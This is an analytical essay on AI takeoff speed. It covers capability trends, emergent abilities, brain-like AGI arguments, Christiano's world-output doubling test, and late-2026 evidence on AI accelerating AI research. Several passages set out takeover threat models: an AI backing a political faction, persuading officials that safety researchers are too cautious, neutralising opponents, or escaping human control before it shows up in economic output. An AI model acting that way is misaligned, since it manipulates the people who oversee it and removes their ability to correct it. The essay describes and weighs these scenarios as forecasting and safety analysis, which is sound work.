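A new ingredient should show up as a break in the trend of what AI can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from a few seconds to around an hour. The doubling time since 2024 looked shorter, at about four months, and METR got a similar figure for the period since 2023 when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. By then the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models, so the newest results had wide margins of error.

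Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests into one score. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that two straight lines fitted the best scores over time better than one. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until roughly April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards.

Neither change was a discontinuity, because progress pulled ahead of the old trend over many releases. A year after the bend, the best score on Epoch AI's index would have been about ten months ahead of the old trend. If METR's measure doubled every four months instead of every seven, it would be about nine months ahead after a year. Reasoning may explain the faster progress on the index, but the dates match only loosely, because the bend came a few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024.

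*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) gives a much higher estimate of how fast the computing power needed to match an existing model's capability falls. The usual figure, for ordinary training up to 2023, is about threefold a year. MIRI's estimate for 2023 to 2025, which includes later stages of training, is between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. In the comments, a reader objected that a couple of models drove the result. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computing power, so the next models to match them looked like great advances. If those inefficiently trained models were excluded, the reader expected the estimate to fall back to about the earlier figure.

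Steven Byrnes, who studies what safe AI modelled on the brain would require, is sceptical of all these rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, his 2026 essay, discusses three well-known estimates that costs halve every six to eight months. He argues that their close agreement is a coincidence. He thinks the two estimates for the cost of training are misleading, for different reasons, and that the third, for the cost of running a model, is right.

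### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A steady average could still hide sudden changes in particular abilities. Christiano had considered the idea that understanding "clicks", so that a mind goes from understanding very little to nearly everything because everything is connected, but he said he did not yet understand the argument. Yudkowsky replied that he meant something slightly different, that training on enough different problems may eventually produce a core of skills that also works on other kinds of problems. But he added that many things had seemed to click at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

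In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could rarely add three-digit numbers, while the largest usually could.

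A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that over 92 percent of the claimed cases in one large collection of tests relied on two ways of scoring, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual.

The earlier example of an AI that cannot recover from its mistakes shows how this can happen. The comparison below shows a partial-credit score and an all-or-nothing score for a 100-step task.

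| Accuracy at each step | Average number of correct steps | Whole tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90 | 0.003% |
| 97% | 97 | 5% |
| 99% | 99 | 37% |
| 99.7% | 99.7 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.9 | 90% |

Raising the share of correct steps from 97 to 99.7 percent is a small improvement by that measure, but it turns a model that nearly always fails to finish its tasks into one that usually succeeds.

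Schaeffer and colleagues' reply therefore weakens one piece of evidence for a missing ingredient, because ordinary improvement at each step can make success on the whole task rise sharply without any new discovery. But "mirage" is too strong a word if the customer needs the whole task done, since a 100-line program with one wrong line may not run. People can forecast this kind of threshold, unlike one that depends on a new discovery, if they know the accuracy at each step and the number of steps, but they often know neither in advance.

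### Hardware already waiting

The date of a discovery matters because the transformer's advantage grows with computing power. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a modern model's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year as computing power grows 4.1-fold. A tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.2, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 11.

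If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, and developers had somehow bought just as many chips to train LSTMs, the discovery would have been worth 352 times as much computing power on arrival, instead of 77. That is still only about four years of growth in training compute, but it would have come in one step. Richard Ngo's guess that insight and computing power had become complements seems right for this case.

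Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a valuable idea of this kind may show only a modest benefit in a small experiment, and that some ideas might even make small models worse. This is a problem for Christiano's argument, which relies on people noticing a promising approach and investing in it early. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such methods as weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to how much progress is still to come.

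Yudkowsky had imagined the extreme case, in which somebody adds reflection to abilities that chimpanzees already have, such as perception, memory and a store of concepts, and gets roughly a human mind. With a hundred times as many chips, the same person could then build a brain a hundred times as large, with some of its thoughts running 10,000 times as fast. This brain would have more brainpower than went into designing it, so it could design something better.

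Scott Alexander drew a calmer conclusion from the same spare hardware in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He was answering people who think AGI must be far off because language models will never reach it. He argued that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, which they have now done. If someone found a new approach in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain. Alexander expected laboratories to ignore new approaches while language models kept improving. If progress stopped, they would try several existing ideas, and after some months of confusion, progress would continue from where it had left off at about the same speed.

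In Alexander's version, existing hardware fills a gap in the trend, while in Yudkowsky's it lifts AI far above the trend. Which is more likely depends on how good the new method is at first. If it starts slightly worse than the language models it replaces, the existing hardware helps it catch up, but if it is a thousand times as efficient from the start, the same hardware produces a jump in capability.

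### A brain-like method

Byrnes (2025) makes the most detailed recent case for a jump in *Foom & Doom 1*. He believes in a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and will never acquire, whatever developers add to them. He offers the human cortex as proof that such a core exists, and regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across the brain. The instructions for building it fit into a small genome, yet people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, despite decades of research.

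Byrnes illustrates the difference with business. People can start a company and build it up to $1 billion in annual revenue without guidance from a more intelligent being. In his view, existing AI was nowhere near doing the same without people. He also thinks most researchers underestimate how general the right method would be. They expect someone, perhaps another AI, to develop the system needed for each new kind of robot. But a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot by practising for a few hours, and he expects AGI to do the same.

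His estimates are far outside the usual range:

- AGI at human level and speed would need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card, even for training.
- Going from a system that seems irrelevant to one far beyond people would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. A well-known scenario based on language models, *AI 2027*, puts the equivalent figure in the millions.
- The same transition would take two years at most, and perhaps no time at all, if a single training run passed both levels.

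The first of these implies a thousand times less computing power than developers were using to train language models in 2022. If the largest training runs have kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the gap in 2026 is about 280,000-fold, equal to nearly nine years of growth. The real jump would be larger, because the new system would also do things that Byrnes thinks no language model could do at any size.

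His argument does not rely on recursive self-improvement, which separates him from both Yudkowsky and Christiano. By the time an AI is excellent at AI research, he argues, it already has the kind of competence that works in every field, and the disputed part of its development is over. He doubts that anyone would sell or even use early versions of the new method, because language models would do everything better until it was almost finished, and an engineer would gain more by improving the method than by turning it into a product.

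Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare. His examples of ideas that people could have had years earlier include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He suggests that the proof might be complicated, or might be elegant and merely hard to find. Either way, a valuable answer can go undiscovered for a long time. But Byrnes also predicts that language models will remain research aids, comparable to Google or a programming library, and that prediction looks less safe now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

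### The replies to Byrnes

One commenter thought Byrnes had answered a weak version of Christiano's argument, in which someone would have found the method already. In the stronger version, people will have a poor form of the method before a good one. The first brain-like systems might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, and laboratories with enormous data centres could afford to run them. So more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone would probably have used a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research. Developers might also combine the early form with language models, which would make it part of the existing trend.

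Byrnes thought that adding imitation to a brain-like system would hold it back. He argued that a language model learns to say what it sees people say in a certain situation, whereas a person who hears something baffling asks what it means. The commenter replied that people learn a great deal from what others say and do, whatever one calls that learning, and that a system would probably do better if it could learn from much more human text than anyone could read.

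Another commenter asked why the core should be a single thing. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm might consist of, say, 20 innovations. A developer who had found a few of them might have an AGI that was very expensive, or only as able as an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could take much more work. Someone replied that engineers developed the steam engine from simpler engines that worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answered that partial versions would exist but would not impress anyone, because they would only do things that language models could already do.

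He had asked his critics to name the bottleneck. An ingredient that is easy to add cannot slow progress, so people who expect a gradual takeoff need another that is hard to add but whose absence does not stop earlier versions from being impressive. The first commenter proposed efficiency. Going from a thousand times less efficient than the brain to equally efficient would take time, just as the main ideas behind language models took years to develop even though they would fit in a 30-page guide.

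This is a reasonable answer, but it assumes that the inefficient version already does something valuable, which Byrnes denies. His comparison with AlphaZero does not help him much. He likened language models to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo, but the commenter pointed out that the older programs were already strong amateurs, so the comparison implies that language models will automate much of human work before their successor arrives.

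The commenter gave about a 3 percent chance that a small team with modest computing power would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group got there. They gave about a 10 percent chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress, or perhaps 400 times as much computing power, would come before AI could fully automate AI research. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, even the transformer was worth less than that.

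### What would count as evidence

Smooth progress in language models does not refute Byrnes, because he also expects it to continue until something else overtakes them. The same commenter thought the huge investment in AI was weak evidence against a sudden takeoff, by about two to one, because Christiano's side had predicted it and Yudkowsky's had not. Someone who was 80 percent confident in a sudden takeoff would still be 67 percent confident after accounting for that evidence.

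A clearer test is whether language models can do the things Byrnes says they never will. If a descendant of today's models founded a company and took it to $1 billion a year without human help, his central premise would be false. He wrote that people would find out "quite soon". If instead developers kept adding computing power and the models stopped getting better at long, unfamiliar projects, the case for a missing ingredient would be much stronger. Critics of language models disagree about how much of the current approach would then have to be replaced. Alexander reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects them to combine it with something else.

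Alexander also made a rough estimate of how long a new approach might take to arrive. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *T* years will probably last about *T* more. In one common form,

chance of waiting longer than *t* more years = T / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an idea as important as deep learning, which Alexander dated to 2010, it gives a 25 percent chance within about five years. The rule uses only these dates, and he thought the growing number of researchers would shorten the wait.

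Researchers could get more specific warning from experiments. Suppose a new method needs 100 times as much computing power as a language model to do equally well in small tests, but gains on it by a factor of 2.2 with each tenfold increase in scale, as the transformer gained on the LSTM. It will match the language model when the tests are about 700,000 times as large. Researchers who measured the gap at several sizes could anticipate this while the new method was still much worse. If the hardware already exists, though, they could go from the small tests to the largest in a few months, or skip the sizes in between.

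## World output and other measures: which one has to be continuous

If a new method overtook language models, the change would probably appear first in test results, later in sales, and last, if at all, in the size of the economy. Anyone who predicts continuous progress therefore has to choose a measure. In 2018 Christiano chose world economic output, the broadest one available.

### The four-year doubling test

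Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and over eight years before it first doubled within two. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period starts. Otherwise any growing economy that doubled in a year would fit the prediction, because its output would also double over a four-year period that included that year.

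An economy that doubles every *n* years grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year.

| Time to double | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| 23 years (roughly the world's recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The test requires four years of growth averaging about six times the recent rate before any year in which world output doubles. The next table gives three hypothetical paths to such a year.

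| Growth in years 1 to 4 | Growth in year 5 | Output after year 4, compared with the start | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, 12%, 25%, 45% | 100% | 2.13 times | Pass |
| 3%, 8%, 20%, 40% | 100% | 1.87 times | Fail |
| 3%, 4%, 6%, 10% | 100% | 1.25 times | Fail |

The second path fails the test even though growth of 40 percent in one year would astonish everyone. A narrow failure would therefore do little to weaken Christiano's broader claim that the world will already look very strange when the most powerful AI arrives. And if output never doubles within a year, the test can't be used to judge how AI arrived.

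Christiano chose the factor of four because he thought a faster acceleration would be unprecedented. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found two apparent precedents. World output seems to have doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, though no earlier doubling had taken 24,000 years or less. Christiano accepted the correction, but suspected better data would make both changes look more gradual. Estimates of world output in 10,000 BC are mostly guesses about population.

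### How fast AI output can grow without failing the test

In a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post which argued that AI might hardly affect growth until it was about to transform everything, Christiano described a simple model. If AI is a perfect substitute for human work, world output is human output *H* plus AI output *A*. Suppose human output grows by 3 percent a year and AI output multiplies by *g*. The first one-year doubling then begins when

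1.03H + gA = 2(H + A), or A / H = 0.97 / (g − 2)

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output as a share of human output when the one-year doubling begins | Growth of world output over the previous four years | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 194% | 3.1 times | Pass |
| 3-fold | 97% | 2.2 times | Pass |
| 4-fold | 49% | 1.7 times | Fail |
| 5-fold | 32% | 1.5 times | Fail |
| 10-fold | 12% | 1.3 times | Fail |

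The dividing line is about 3.2-fold growth a year, close to the threefold that Christiano gave. AI output in the model grows at a steady rate, but if that rate is tenfold a year, AI output rises from about a thousandth of human output to an eighth in two years and doubles the whole economy in the third.

Christiano thought at the time that AI output was growing by more than threefold a year, and he raised his estimate of the chance of failing the test from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. Almost all of that probability was for narrow failures. He gave less than 10 percent to a much more abrupt change of the kind people at MIRI had described. Business spending on AI has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year since 2023, which is also fast enough to fail the test, though spending is only a rough substitute for output.

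Christiano expected the real economy to support his forecast more strongly than the model did, because people and AI produce more together than they would separately. For example, if AI can do only short tasks, people can plan the long ones and give it the pieces, so AI raises output while it is still weak. He thought there was perhaps a 30 percent chance that this effect alone would make takeoff clearly slow. A reader replied that the effect was small enough to ignore, because the human part of a job soon limits how fast the whole job can go.

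The result could also depend on how a measure of output values AI research. When an AI does research that will bring benefits in three years, someone has to decide what that research is worth today. Christiano thought that takeoff might therefore be fast by some measures and slow by others. He also thought it mattered a great deal how much revenue AI earned before it became transformative. If AI earned tens of trillions of dollars a year, the world would very likely pass the test. If it earned tens or hundreds of billions, the range AI has reached in 2026, the result would depend on what investors thought their speculative AI projects were worth.

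### What world output could miss

Yudkowsky was happy to predict that the world would fail the test, but he did not think the test described his view. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he expects growth to stay around 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He thought world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, but that an AGI able to build its own microscopic machinery could leave the trend without anything pulling it back. On this view, smooth growth in world output is not reassuring, because growth would be just as smooth the day before the catastrophe.

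In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made a broader argument that does not depend on a sudden end. He cared about the *point of no return*, the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He saw no strong reason why the AI abilities that will speed up the economy should be the same ones that will bring about the point of no return, or why the delay before each effect should be the same.

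He thought the point of no return could easily come before AI sped up the world economy. Speeding up the economy means automating many jobs cheaply, designing new products, building factories and displacing established firms. An AI that became the power behind a political faction might not need to do any of this, and could be worth running even if it cost $1 million a day. It might not even need to seize power. If the only serious opposition came from a small group of safety researchers, the AI would only need to persuade officials that those researchers were too cautious, which many respected people would already be saying. People could also bring about the point of no return themselves, for instance if rival superpowers kept their best AI secret and out of the economy.

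Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but on his chart world output was still following the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not clearly take off until about 1850. In comments on a forum copy of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader objected that growth was already speeding up by 1700 and that figures for single countries were more reliable. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, because growth would presumably accelerate there first, but he thought most of his argument still held.

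Regulation could also let AI capability grow without a matching rise in output. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* argues that if governments stop AI from changing housing or medicine, the world could have very strong AI tools without everyone getting rich, and that people would still need a word for this situation.

Even without regulation, a very large improvement in AI can raise output only slightly. Suppose people always buy two kinds of goods in equal amounts, and each kind takes up half of a $100 budget. If one AI makes the first kind ten times cheaper, the same basket costs $55, so people can buy 1.8 times as much as before. If a second AI makes the first kind 10,000 times cheaper than it was originally, the basket costs just over $50, so people can buy about twice as much as before. The second AI is a thousand times better at its work than the first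 but adds only another 10 percent to output.

The test can mislead in both directions, and Kokotajlo described a scenario for each. In the first, useful AI takes years to spread, so output hardly changes, but profits and research progress alarm everyone, many groups have strong systems, and people learn about the danger from small accidents. Takeoff is slow in every way that matters for safety, but growth later jumps from 3 to 300 percent and the world fails the test. In the second, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AGI with little warning. The AGI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, which is too expensive to transform the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Output then rises gradually as costs fall, so the world passes the test, but only after people have lost control.

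### Measures that could give earlier warning

Kokotajlo proposed defining a slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. In a slow takeoff, people would already have seen smaller failures, and several projects would have leading AIs, which would be of different kinds. Many people would be worried, and the world would already be changing in strange ways. He admitted this definition was hard to score precisely, but preferred it to a precise definition of something less important.

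Some of these conditions have rough numerical counterparts, though each would warn of a different thing.

| Measure | What a sharp rise would warn of | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test scores | New abilities, perhaps before anyone sells them | Private models, and work that is messier than the tests |
| Revenue | AI spreading through the economy and paying for its successors | Systems that a developer keeps for its own use |
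| Speed of AI research | Less time left before much stronger systems | Dangerous uses of abilities that already exist |
| One project's lead over its rivals | Power collecting in one place | Dangers that many equal projects share |
| World output | AI changing ordinary life almost everywhere | Anything that happens before AI is in wide use |

Christiano's 2018 argument gives the best reason to expect smooth growth in revenue and output, because investors are trying to increase value. It gives less reason to expect smooth test scores, and almost none to expect that a lead over competitors will stay small. Ranked by their usefulness for safety, these measures fall in nearly the opposite order. A government that waits for world output to double will learn about AI later than one that tracks the speed of research inside the leading laboratories.

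### A steep curve seen every two months

Lukas Gloor pointed out in 2019 that AI capability could grow continuously and still seem to jump for everyone who uses AI, because developers don't release a new leading system every day. If they release one every two months and capability grows fast enough, each system may be far stronger than the last, even though a developer who measured progress daily would find no gap.

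The imaginary index from the start of the debate shows how large the effect can be. Each of its doublings takes 80% as long as the one before.

| Time between two releases | Gain in the index |
| --- | --- |
| Month 0 to month 2 | 11% |
| Month 24 to month 26 | 19% |
| Month 40 to month 42 | 39% |
| Month 54 to month 56 | 3.5-fold |
| Month 56 to month 58 | 8.6-fold |

At month 57 the index is rising by about 3.5 percent a day, a rate someone inside the laboratory could follow. The public gets one system at month 56 and the next, almost nine times as capable by this index, at month 58. Gloor concluded that a project two months ahead of its nearest rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage without any break in the curve. He was unsure how much AGI would favour attackers over defenders, and the lead a project needs depends heavily on that.

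A longer gap between public releases makes the same progress look more sudden, so anyone who uses releases to judge continuity has to allow for changes in how long laboratories hold their models back. Developers can shorten the gaps by releasing more often, and regulators can ask for measurements between releases.

### A decisive lead without a jump

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

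Kokotajlo suggested giving countries military Elo ratings, like those of chess players, and comparing them across time. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. A single modern warship could sink whole fleets of the older type, and later aircraft would have had much the same advantage over earlier ones. If progress becomes 10 times faster, 30 years of it takes 3 years, and if it becomes 100 times faster, less than 4 months. Kokotajlo thought leads of that length were fairly common in technology.

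Kokotajlo argued that a leading project may stay ahead while producing a small share of all discoveries, because it can use its own secret discoveries as well as the public ones available to every project. He was answering the usual objection that no project can invent more than the rest of the world combined. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs took it abroad. But secrets can leak from a country in far more ways than from a company, and if technology advances faster in the future, the company would have to keep its secrets for only a few months or years.

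A few months later Kokotajlo realized that in this reasoning he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. If the world makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader has another 100 secret ones, the leader is a year ahead. If the world's pace rises to 1,000 a year, the same secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead. By Kokotajlo's own rule, a decisive lead is 30 years of progress at the old pace, or 3,000 discoveries, so the leader would need 30 times as many secrets as it has. Keeping a three-year lead through a period of rapid progress is about as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century, unless the leader does much of the world's research itself.

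The correction weakens Kokotajlo's 30 percent estimate but not the main point. As in the imaginary curve, a rival that is always three months behind can still fall further behind in capability. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he found this less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not have to fight its government if it could take control of the government through lobbying and other political means.

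### Where the measures stand in late 2026

World output has shown no sign of the four-year doubling, though many people in the AI industry expect growth to rise soon. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Moll and Imas (2026), cites forecasts of 10 to 15 percent a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and of 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Moll and Imas think that rates above 10 percent are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5 percent, which would already be a massive change, is a more reasonable baseline. They also believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. If they are right, world output is extremely unlikely to complete a four-year doubling before the late 2030s, however capable AI becomes in the meantime.

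Measures of AI research have moved much further. In early November METR published an investigation, based on unusual access to Anthropic, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. If AI caused a full doubling, *k* in the chain-reaction model would be one half.

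Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought the company had already crossed it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

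Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. For that to happen, better AI has to do more research work, that work has to produce more total research progress, and that progress has to yield better AI. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind less about the second, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A twofold speed-up shows that computing power has not yet become a severe limit, but it could become one later. Some of the recent acceleration also came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through new training methods, rather than from AI's own work.

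Test scores may exaggerate how close AI is to replacing human researchers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths in the forecasts were 33 times those AI managed in real work at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The gap was also growing. AI that can do only short tasks may still double the speed of research if people give it enough of them, so the gap does not contradict METR's finding at Anthropic. But it is a reason to distrust extrapolations in which AI soon runs whole research programmes alone.

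So far, AI research has sped up noticeably before world output has, which is the order Kokotajlo thought likely. This is not a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because progress has become faster without a break in the curve.

### Christiano's warning and his test

Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called his most important sentence (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military.

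A week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. He gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the risk of a takeover within three years near 50 percent if the laboratories take no proactive steps. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his view changed partly because of METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from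 OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

These dates leave almost no time for the four-year doubling. If world output grew by 3 percent a year from November 2024 to November 2027, it would have to grow by about 83 percent over the next year to double by November 2028. For a doubling by November 2029, annual growth would have to rise to about 25 percent immediately and stay there for three years. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and soon doubles world output within a year, the test will fail.

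When Christiano raised his odds of failure to between 40 and 50 percent, he wrote that the main reason to find a slow takeoff hard to imagine was expecting transformative AI in the 2020s. At the time he thought the 2030s more likely, which would have given AI time to add trillions of dollars to the economy first. His new estimates leave much less time for that, so by his own reasoning the chance of failing the test should now be higher, even if he expects no sudden jump in AI's abilities.

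The warning fits the rest of his 2018 view better. He wrote that even a slow takeoff would last only a few years, and that people could easily fail to handle it unless they prepared. He also expected AI to visibly speed up AI research, as it has, before becoming overwhelmingly powerful. He seems to have overestimated how far AI would transform the wider economy along the way.

An AI takeover could also happen before the test is settled. Superintelligence might take several years to build enough factories and robots to double world output, so the economy could complete its four-year doubling under AI control. Christiano told Patel that people might be unable to compete with or control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Such a system could become dangerous before doing any work in the economy, so neither output nor revenue would provide a warning.

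His practical advice, which concerns one project's lead over another, is that laboratories should stop improving their training methods until they can protect them. He thinks this would take at least some months and possibly a year. Constantin reports him saying that unsophisticated intruders had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a laboratory later slowed down because it saw its models becoming dangerous, a rival with stolen methods could carry on.
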